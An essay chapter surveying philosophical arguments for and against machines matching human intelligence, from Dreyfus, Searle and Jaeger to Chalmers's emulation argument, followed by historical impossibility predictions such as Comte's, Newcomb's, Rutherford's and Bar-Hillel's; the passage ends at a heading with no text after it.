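Some writers think a machine so unlike us could never match our abilities. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that ordinary human competence depends on having a body, needs and a culture. He argued this in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he reissued in 1992 with a new introduction.

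### Skill without rules

Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day, in which programmers tried to reproduce intelligence with symbols and explicit rules. He predicted a performance gap because he thought skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A learner driver may change gear at the speed the instructor recommended, but an experienced driver responds to the hill, the load and the sound of the engine without consulting any rule.

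Rules also need interpreting. Suppose someone programs a robot waiter to bring the bill when the customers have finished eating. Empty plates are a good sign, unless the customers are waiting for dessert, or one of them has gone outside to take a call. Each exception has exceptions of its own. People can handle these cases because they have a sense of what matters in a restaurant, which Dreyfus called the background. He thought nobody could write the background down as facts and rules, because interpreting them would require more background.

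Dreyfus argued that AI researchers needed at least one of four assumptions and treated them as certain, although each was only a hypothesis. Modern neural networks depend on these assumptions much less than rule-based programs did.

| Assumption | What it claims | Do neural networks need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Neurons work like on/off switches in a digital computer | No. A network can be useful however real neurons work |
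| Psychological | The mind applies formal rules to pieces of information | No. Engineers can build a network without any theory of how people think |
| Epistemological | Formal rules can express all knowledge, even if people don't think with them | Only in a weak sense. A network that drives is a formal description of driving, but nobody could have written it |
| Ontological | The world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can represent | Mostly not. Networks learn from pixels or text, without a list of facts |

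Most of the critique therefore does not apply to neural networks. Their success also partly vindicates Dreyfus, since programs became good at vision and conversation only after engineers stopped writing the rules by hand. But he was wrong to infer a limit on computers from the failure to find rules. Turing had already written in 1950 that no search could be long enough to show that such rules don't exist.

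By 1992 Dreyfus agreed that networks could capture some of what rules had missed, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns. A network that learns from photographs which animals are dangerous might learn to detect teeth, or it might detect tall grass. He suggested that a network might need human desires and emotions and a body like ours to settle on the patterns that people find natural.

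This is a claim about inductive bias, and LLMs are evidence against it. They have no body, but they generalise about language much as people do, presumably because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. Before LLMs, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat cited a human counterexample described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine was blind from birth, could not use her hands and had learned most of what she knew from books that others read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings and a body that moved around in the world. That is true, but feelings and a moving body are a much weaker requirement than a normal human body. His argument is more convincing for manual skills, which text describes poorly.

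### Guessing at explanations

Erik Larson, who trained as a philosopher and a programmer, argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that machines lack a more specific ability, abduction, which is the step from a fact to a plausible explanation of it. If every bean in a bag is white, we can deduce that any bean from it is white. If a hundred beans from the bag have all been white, we infer by induction that the rest are too. In abduction, we might see a white bean on the floor and guess that it fell out of the bag. The guess may be wrong, since there are endless other explanations, such as a mouse bringing the bean from next door.

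In his Mind Matters review of Larson's book, Dembski explains the argument that people somehow pick out the few relevant hypotheses from an almost unlimited range, and that nobody knows how to make a computer do this. Larson thinks no combination of deduction and induction is enough. But he calls AGI unproven, not impossible, and seems eager to hear from anyone with a good idea. He describes a performance gap in the systems of his time and gives no reason why it has to be permanent.

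Larson's other main argument is that machines can't represent the knowledge on which meaning depends. His evidence includes Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people can easily interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Dembski wrote in his review that machines do no better than chance on these, but this was already out of date. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had reported a score of about 90% on the standard set. They suspected that programs were exploiting accidental clues, so they built a harder set, on which people scored 94% and the best program 79%. GPT-4 scored about 87% on the harder set in 2023.

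Medical diagnosis is a closer test of abduction. Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google gave a language model 302 difficult case reports from a medical journal. Its ten suggestions for each case included the right diagnosis 59% of the time, compared with 34% for doctors working without help. Programmers had not given it a list of diseases to choose from. But the people who wrote the reports had already chosen which facts to include, and on a hospital ward much of a doctor's skill lies in noticing the relevant facts.

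### Uses that nobody can list

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that a creature has to work out which facts are relevant before it can infer anything, even by abduction. In their view, algorithms never face this task because they operate in a "small world", where somebody has already defined what counts as a problem. Organisms live in a "large world" of vague and misleading signs and have to turn its ill-defined problems into well-defined ones.

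The biologist Johannes Jaeger had already helped to develop the argument with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base it on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a creature's surroundings offer it. A low wall, for instance, is a seat to an adult and an obstacle to a toddler. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

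1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
3. An algorithm therefore can't deal with them.
4. So no computer, even inside a robot, can fully achieve AGI.

Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver. You can use it to drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and if you tie it to a stick you can spear a fish. You could not deduce that it can spear fish from knowing that it opens paint tins. New uses also appear as the world changes, and nobody in 1900 could have listed prising the battery out of a phone as one of them.

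Step 2 is convincing, but step 3 doesn't follow from it, because a program doesn't need a list. Nobody could list every multiplication, yet a short program can do any of them. The uses of a screwdriver are harder because no known formula generates them, but a program can discover uses by trial and error. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over with ramps. When the hiders began to lock the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, a use the researchers had not foreseen.

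Jaeger and colleagues say that algorithms can't solve problems that the simulator's rules do not encode "explicitly or implicitly", so they could answer that the rules already contained this trick. But if the rules implicitly contained box-riding, then the laws of physics implicitly contained the fish spear. A robot can also explore the real world, which is far richer than the simulator. Its camera gives it only numbers in a fixed format, but our eyes also send the brain signals from a fixed set of cell types.

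LLMs can also describe uses for objects that their developers never listed. Psychologists measure this ability in people by asking for unusual uses of everyday objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) gave 256 people and three chatbots such a test, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, though the best human answers were as good or better. In the same year, Google DeepMind combined a language model with a robot arm in a system called RT-2, which picked a rock when someone asked for an improvised hammer.

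These results refute the claim that a program can handle only the uses its programmers thought of. They don't show that a program can find a use new to everyone, because people have used rocks as hammers since prehistory and have written about thousands of odd uses for ropes and boxes. A good test would be to give a robot an unfamiliar object and a practical problem, then compare its solution with people's solutions.

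Roli and colleagues also stress the human ability to switch between ways of seeing a problem. Their example is a riddle, found in the coffee room of a mathematics department, that looks like algebra. To solve it, the reader has to ignore what the digits mean and count the closed loops in their shapes, two in an 8 and one in a 6. The riddle illustrates finding the relevant feature well, but such riddles circulate online, so a chatbot that solves one may only be remembering it.

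The harder part of the argument concerns goals. Roli and colleagues count setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, and think a system must want something before it can have a goal. Jaeger and colleagues trace wanting to the fact that organisms constantly rebuild themselves and die if they stop. In their view, things can be good or bad for a bacterium but not for an algorithm, so nothing is relevant to an algorithm. In the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a commenter objects that the paper's emphasis on an organism's internal history is an obscure way of describing memory, which LLMs have in their weights (their adjustable values). This objection does not answer the point about survival, because an LLM's weights do nothing to keep it in existence.

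Still, having something at stake may not be necessary for performing well. A plumber can fix a leak because the customer wants it fixed, and needs only to work out what matters for that purpose. The ability that Jaeger and colleagues describe also cannot be what distinguishes general intelligence, since they attribute it to all living things, including bacteria.

The argument implies a performance gap, but perhaps a small one. Roli and colleagues allow that computers may acquire "quite impressive and general abilities". Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can approximate cognitive processes, but insist that an approximation only mimics real agency. If machines could mimic agency well enough to do everything people do, the argument would support only an understanding gap.

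### The Chinese room

Searle's argument concerns only understanding. He was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

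In the imaginary room where his answers pass for a native speaker's, Searle receives three batches of Chinese writing. He doesn't know that the people outside call them a script, a story and questions, or that they call his English rulebook a program. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning in three steps:

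1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

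McCarthy was not persuaded. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks Jekyll might, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole later developed this idea. Cole argues that if someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will express the memories and opinions of somebody other than Searle. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't prove that nobody in the room understands it.

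Searle replies that the only reason to suppose there is a second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that the systems reply doesn't show that anything understands Chinese. But his argument needs the stronger conclusion that nothing does, and he reaches it by looking for understanding in himself.

Our intuitions about this example are also hard to trust, because the work is far beyond what a person could do. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, Searle would need about 3,000 years to produce the first word or piece of one.

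According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but one connected to cameras and limbs could learn what a hamburger is by handling one. Searle answers that even if some of the symbols reaching him came from a camera, and some of those he sent out moved a robot's arms, he would still be matching shapes and would not know he was operating a robot. His answer works against anyone who thinks the person in the control room has to understand, but if understanding could belong to the whole robot, the robot reply survives for the same reason as the systems reply.

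None of this limits what machines can do. Searle has no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He also agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would rightly assume it had a mind until we learned that it ran on a formal program.

### Life and consciousness

If running a program isn't enough for a mind, something else about brains must matter. Searle thought it was their biology, and he called his view biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently defended a version of this view for consciousness, meaning experiences such as tasting chocolate or feeling pain. Seth thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that emotions and the sense of self grow out of this. In a computer, software is cleanly separate from hardware, but a brain's processing can't be separated from the living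 cells that do it.

The usual objection is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. Your behaviour would never change, and it seems odd that your consciousness would fade without your noticing. Seth doubts that any chip could match a neuron's responses exactly, because a neuron's activity is closely connected to how it keeps itself alive.

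Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on the present course, but more plausible if machines become more like living things. He also warns against assuming that intelligence brings consciousness just because humans have both. His view allows for an unconscious machine that outperforms people at everything, so it predicts only an understanding gap.

People often have quite different reasons for doubting that computers could be conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort these objections by strength. According to the weakest, the right computation is not enough for consciousness, but a digital machine might still have whatever else is needed. According to stronger ones, giving a digital machine the right structure faces serious practical obstacles, and according to the strongest, it is impossible. The paper covers 14 objections, but its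 authors caution against treating that number as evidence and disagree with one another about how good the objections are.

Campero and colleagues also classify the objections by what a computer supposedly lacks. It may lack an ability, such as the non-computable insight that Penrose attributes to humans. Or it may have the abilities but work in the wrong way, for example because it is digital and not analog, or have the wrong physical make-up. Only a missing ability would produce a performance gap. Versions of enactivism, which ties the mind to a living body's interaction with its surroundings, differ in whether they imply such a gap. In one version, consciousness needs a connection with the environment that no computer can reproduce, which implies that a computer would behave differently. In another, a conscious thing must only be part of a living system, which implies nothing about behaviour.

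### "Just predicting the next word"

A more popular objection is that LLMs can't think because they just predict the next token. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that by the same standard people are "just next-child producers", since evolution favoured whatever left more descendants. A simple goal can produce a complicated system. For instance, the best way to predict what follows "3,417 + 2,688 =" is to add the two numbers. Several leading theories also describe the brain as a prediction device, and most LLMs now receive further training with other goals.

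Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that evolution may have had a richer environment than online text. Their comparison shows that a simple training goal doesn't rule out thought, but they don't claim it shows that LLMs think. They think the objection "it's just a machine" is no better, because it either defines thought as human or doesn't specify what the machine lacks.

They exempt critics who identify something missing. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, for example, showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Hussain and colleagues treat such gaps in performance as evidence of how far a model's abilities extend, not as proof that it has none.

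They also exempt Searle, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who chat through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but it can't help when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller thus expected a system that lacks meaning to fail at some tasks. They tried a similar request on GPT-2, which replied with nonsense, but current chatbots give sensible advice. Searle can accept that result and still deny that the chatbot understands. Bender and Koller would have to argue that the advice fails in less familiar emergencies, or that the chatbot has learned from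 more than form, since many current models train on images as well as text.

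## The case that nothing bars machines from catching up

The main evidence against a permanent gap is the human brain. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and has general intelligence, so a physical system can have it. Searle, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith all accept that the brain works by physical processes, so they need to explain why people could never build something else with the same abilities.

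The brain's existence doesn't prove that we can build a machine to match it. The sun shows that nuclear fusion releases enormous amounts of energy, but engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s and still haven't succeeded. A brain is also not a digital computer, so the argument needs a principle that connects physics with computation.

### Can a computer simulate a brain?

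Every computation is a physical process. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) explains that activities as different as multiplying on an abacus and running a flight simulator on a chip obey the same laws of physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that, conversely, a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. This is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

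"Finitely realizable" covers any object people can experiment on, which presumably includes a brain. A machine operates by "finite means" if each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that someone could write out in full. A simulation is perfect if no one could distinguish the computer from the object by experimenting on the inputs and outputs. If the object behaves randomly, the computer only has to produce each result with the right probability.

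An ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate every finite system in classical physics. A pendulum can start at any angle in a continuous range, and there are more such angles than there are possible inputs on a tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could perfectly simulate every real, finite system, as far as physicists knew. It can't compute any more functions of whole numbers than a Turing machine can, but it does some tasks faster. If it can simulate a brain, an ordinary computer can approximate that brain as closely as anyone likes, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful.

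Turing explained in 1950 why an approximation might be enough. He agreed that the nervous system is continuous, but pointed out that the analog calculating machines of his day were too. Such a machine gives a slightly inaccurate value for π. A digital computer can't predict that exact value, but it can imitate the machine by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14 and so on with suitable probabilities.

Deutsch gives his principle the same status as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. He also allows that the laws of physics might have permitted a device that computes what no Turing machine can. Penrose, who presented Deutsch's paper to the Royal Society, thinks the brain uses physics of this kind. Citing the principle can't refute him, because he would deny that it holds for brains.

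Landgrebe and Smith have a more practical objection. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time *t* according to the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where H describes the system's energy, including how its parts interact, and ħ is a constant of nature. To run this calculation for a brain, somebody would need H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could obtain these.

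They are surely right at the level of particles. An exact description of *n* particles with two states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 particles need about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer wouldn't have to store all those numbers, but somebody would still have to measure the brain, and measuring a single object changes its quantum state, so nobody can read that state completely.

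They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history and wouldn't predict an open environment. This argument is much less convincing, because a real brain can't predict an open environment either. A simulated brain connected to cameras and limbs would be an AGI if it coped with the world as well as the original.

### Brain emulation

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asks for much less than a copy of every particle. By "emulation" he means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues as follows:

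1. The human brain is a machine, a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
4. Therefore, unless something defeats the process, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so Searle's doubts about whether an emulation would understand anything don't affect step 3. Chalmers also doesn't require the machine to be a computer, so a device that used Penrose's non-computable physics would count. This answers Penrose only by giving up the claim that a digital computer would be enough.

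One could also reject step 1 by holding that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical. But he sees little evidence that consciousness affects behaviour in ways nobody could emulate, though he doesn't consider the matter settled.

Step 2 is the hardest to support, and work on small brains gives mixed evidence. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Decades later nobody could reproduce all of its behaviour on a computer, partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. But in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain of more than 125,000 neurons from its wiring and the chemical signals its neurons use. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model accurately predicted which other neurons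 respond to taste and are needed to start feeding.

The fly simulation treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. It leaves out almost everything the neuron's molecules do, which shows that some brain models can be useful without describing every particle. But predicting how a fly starts to feed is far short of emulating a fly, and the human brain has almost 700,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

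### Evolution and luck

Chalmers's second argument doesn't depend on copying brains. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster.

He lists several ways to resist this. Evolution may have had supernatural help, as Dembski believes, or it may have needed a history too long and complex for anyone to repeat. It may also have needed extraordinary luck. Luck is especially hard to rule out, because any creatures intelligent enough to ask the question would find that evolution had produced them, even if it produced intelligence on only one planet in a trillion.

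In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom noted that octopuses and crows evolved complex behaviour largely independently of our ancestors. Our existence doesn't depend on these animals being clever, so their abilities are better evidence than ours that evolution can produce complex behaviour without extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't show how likely the last steps to human intelligence were.

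### What could stop it

Both of Chalmers's conclusions include the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. He considers four main ones:

| Defeater | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|
| Disaster, such as a global war or an accident with nanotechnology | He can't rule it out, and AI systems might cause one themselves |
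| Lack of energy, money or other resources | Possible, but foreseeable energy supplies are probably sufficient |
| Disinclination, if people or machines don't want to create more intelligent systems | Possible, especially as the event draws near |
| Active prevention by legal, financial or military means | Entirely possible, but perhaps not forever |

He thinks the last two are the most likely. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't prevent such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

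Prinz (2013), a commentator on the paper, notes that how likely the outcome is depends on how likely the defeaters are, so the argument isn't a forecast that AI will arrive. But most of these defeaters wouldn't support the permanent-gap thesis. For example, if governments banned the research forever, machines would stay behind because people had stopped improving them.

Chalmers acknowledges that resource limits are a borderline case. If a machine needed more energy than anyone could ever supply, one could say either that people had the capacity to build it but lacked the energy, or that they never had the capacity. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the capacity exists, so their objection is not a defeater in Chalmers's sense.

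### The missing proof

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport argues that nobody has proved that AI can't succeed, though he doesn't predict that it will. Failing to find a program for some ability doesn't prove that none exists. To prove that, someone would have to derive a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, as Turing did for the problem of determining whether any given program will stop.

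Later in the draft, Rapaport concedes that "cognition" is an informal notion, so it may be impossible to prove mathematically that it isn't computable. This weakens his argument, because if no such proof is possible, the lack of one is poor evidence that cognition is computable. He proposes taking one ability at a time, such as vision or language, defining it precisely, and seeing whether a program can do it. This makes the question partly experimental, with each new program serving as evidence.

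### What neural networks can represent

One theorem seems to imply that machines can match every human ability. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that neural networks with a single hidden layer are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a bounded domain and any margin of error, some such network stays within that margin of the function everywhere on the domain.

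For example, suppose that a network has to compute *x*² for values of *x* between 0 and 1. Let r(z) equal *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with five hidden units can compute

g(x) = 0.2·r(x) + 0.4·r(x − 0.2) + 0.4·r(x − 0.4) + 0.4·r(x − 0.6) + 0.4·r(x − 0.8).

Each unit bends the graph at one point, which gives five straight pieces that follow the curve. At *x* = 0.5 the network outputs 0.26, and the correct answer is 0.25. The error is never more than 0.01, and ten units would reduce it to 0.0025. This limit isn't guaranteed outside the domain. At *x* = 3 the network outputs 4.6, but the correct answer is 9.

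If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone has perceived to what they do next, some neural network can presumably approximate it. This holds even if thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor believed. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best be "mere implementations" of such a symbolic system. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that networks can also approximate the functions a symbolic theory specifies. A network that merely implemented the symbolic system behind human thought would still be enough to close the performance gap.

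Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks are not limited by their capacity to represent functions. They object that the theorem doesn't establish whether training on finite data will ever find the right network. They also object that it covers only a fixed function on a bounded domain, whereas the world is open and human behaviour may not follow any stable function.

The point about training is correct, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone can build an AGI. The theorem also sets no limit on how large the network may need to be. Mathematicians have known since 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, but that is no reason to think polynomials will match human intelligence. The objection about stability is weaker. People answer the same question differently on different days, but often because of what has happened in between, and designers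 can include that history in the input. An LLM's reply, for instance, depends on the whole conversation so far.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes a similar point about rules of thumb. If famous competitors usually win, betting on the more famous one is a good rule, but the correlation doesn't ensure that any process of adaptation will discover it. Van Rooij and colleagues object to arguments of this general kind by quoting Fodor, who said that being possible in principle "bakes no bread".

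### The comparison with flight

Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on how hard it is to reproduce a human mind, as do van Rooij and colleagues. A common reply is that engineers learned to fly without copying birds. Aircraft have fixed wings and engines, and their designers never needed a model of a pigeon's muscles and nerves. Similarly, a machine might match human abilities by quite different means.

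The comparison is fair but limited, because aircraft match birds only at flying. No aircraft can also perch on a twig, find its own food and reproduce. AGI is more like matching everything a bird does, because it has to match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Progress might also be uneven. Chalmers considers the possibility that machines could become much better at programming without becoming correspondingly good at science or making peace, and he calls it an open question how closely such abilities go together.

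### What remains open

Together, these arguments make a good case that no known barrier in principle prevents a machine from performing as well as people do, but they don't establish when or how one might be built. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He considered brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning all possible methods, and doubted only that anyone would succeed by writing the whole program by hand.

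The arguments also don't show that a digital machine would be conscious. In *Will AI Succeed?* Rapaport describes a friendly computer with a pressure sensor. A user hits it, and the next day it greets him coldly and complains that he hurt it. Programmers could have built this with the technology of the time, but that leaves open whether the computer felt anything. Rapaport also quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who sees no obstacle in principle to human-level AI, with the possible exception of conscious experience.

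Where the two sides disagree about performance, the dispute comes down to four cruxes.

Landgrebe and Smith say that matching people requires a model of people, and Rapaport says it doesn't. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), most current AI systems reproduce the mind's outputs by different internal mechanisms. Such systems may be poor theories of the human mind, but a system that explains the mind poorly could still do everything that people do.

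*From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* states that all cognitive systems, natural and artificial, have limited resources for computation. If a problem is intractable for every physical system, people can't solve it either, so it can't create a gap between us and machines. Defenders of a permanent gap need to identify something that only people have, such as Dembski's transcendent source of information or Penrose's non-computable physics. A head start from evolution would also create a gap, but only as long as engineers couldn't make up for it.

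Deutsch's principle and the approximation theorem concern what is possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith can accept nearly all of this and still say that nobody will ever obtain the necessary models. To answer them, their opponents need evidence about what engineers can build and train.

People have often declared something impossible shortly before somebody did it. AI researchers have also repeatedly promised success too early. Chalmers thinks these failures should make us more cautious, even though many of the promises weren't obviously unreasonable at the time. Both kinds of failed prediction can mislead us if we remember only the most embarrassing examples.

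## What became of earlier claims of impossibility

People often respond to the claim that AGI is impossible by pointing out that experts once said the same about flying machines. They rarely give the experts' reasons, and some of their quotations leave out important words or have no known source. The reasons matter because the comparison weakens an argument for a permanent gap only if that argument resembles the ones that failed.

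### Stars, aircraft and atoms

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in *Cours de philosophie positive* that we could never by any means study the chemical composition of the stars. He reasoned that we can observe them only by sight, which could reveal their shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but nothing about what they are made of.

Comte was right that astronomers had only light to work with, but he underestimated what light can reveal. Each chemical element absorbs particular colours, which leaves dark lines in a star's spectrum. Joseph Fraunhofer had studied such lines in sunlight in 1814, and in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff used a pair of them to show that the sun contains sodium. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) reports that William Huggins and William Miller had found five familiar elements in the star Aldebaran by 1864, along with four that they misidentified.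 Astronomers could not measure how much of each element a star contains until the middle of the twentieth century, because doing so required atomic physics that nobody had in 1864.

Comte was more careful than his reputation suggests. He warned that it would be rash to fix the limits of knowledge too precisely, and advised suspending judgement in unclear cases. The English version in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction* replaces this warning with an ellipsis. Lists of bad predictions leave out his correct prediction, in the same chapter, that astronomers would soon measure the distances to some stars. Friedrich Bessel did so in 1838.

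The American astronomer Simon Newcomb doubted that people would soon fly. He began his 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?* by saying that the answer depended on whether we made the necessary scientific discoveries. In the same article, he predicted that the first successful flyer would "carry nothing heavier than an insect" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009).

Newcomb predicted that the first successful flying machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect, based on an argument about size. If you double every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. The calculation is correct, but lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine only has to fly about 1.4 times as fast. The Wright brothers built an engine light enough to provide the speed, worked out how to steer, and flew in December 1903.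 Newcomb also thought that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall, but wings still provide lift as an aircraft slows down close to the ground.

Newcomb's best-known sentence on flight comes from his book *Side-lights on Astronomy* (1906), which appeared before the Wrights' public demonstrations. As quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it almost perfectly demonstrated that nobody could build a practical flying machine from "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force". This claim covered only known means. In October 1903 he had written that the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. He was wrong to think that flight needed new forces, but he did not say it was permanently impossible.

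A harsher sentence, in which Newcomb calls flight "utterly impossible", also circulates. The history of mathematics site MacTutor lists it without a source on its page *Simon Newcomb*. Carter and Carter (2010), in *Newcomb looked to astronomy's future*, found hundreds of websites mocking him for another remark, about the limits of astronomy, but few that gave its context.

The people closest to success could be just as pessimistic. In a 1908 speech reproduced in Aviation Quotations, Wilbur Wright confessed that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.

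At a meeting in Leicester on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to *The Times*. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus could release many times the energy it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they produced.

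Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed by the report of Rutherford's claim. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, which have no electric charge. Szilard realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. In 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei split, and in 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced a chain reaction. Nuclear power stations now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. Rutherford was right about protons and lithium, but he treated the one known process as the only one.

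### A box in a pen

The closest parallel in AI comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story's next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

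Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", when the box is a toy box. An English speaker knows this at once, because a toy box doesn't fit into a writing pen. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the relevant knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, since someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The machine would have to draw such conclusions when a person would, and nobody had a serious proposal for making it do so.

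Bar-Hillel's claims in the paper vary greatly in strength. He says in one place that he knows of no program that could do the job, in another that none is imaginable, and in others that good automatic translation is out of the question for the foreseeable future. He was right about the foreseeable future, since automatic translation remained unreliable for more than fifty years. But Bar-Hillel (1962) made a stronger claim in *The Future of Machine Translation*, writing that it seemed quite certain that machine translations "will never approach" the quality of translations by qualified people, even for scientific texts.

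Today's chatbots translate the sentence about the pen correctly. Their training data may include discussions of this famous example, but they also do well on new sentences that require the same kind of knowledge, such as the harder Winograd schemas. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he didn't foresee that a program could acquire much of it by learning to predict text.

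Bar-Hillel (1953) came close to foreseeing models like GPT-3. He wrote that accurate automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or some combination of the two. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, and training sets their values. But by 1962 Bar-Hillel considered hopes for learning machines premature at best and wild fantasy at worst.

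Dembski's remark that accurate translation remained a dud described the systems of 2018 and made no claim of impossibility that later progress could refute. It was still too harsh for the time. Two months before his post, Microsoft researchers had announced that their system matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. The professionals showed no clear preference on accuracy when they judged single sentences, but they preferred the human versions of whole articles. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but the 2024 report on the main annual translation competition still carried the subtitle "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

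### Chess, a table and impossible languages
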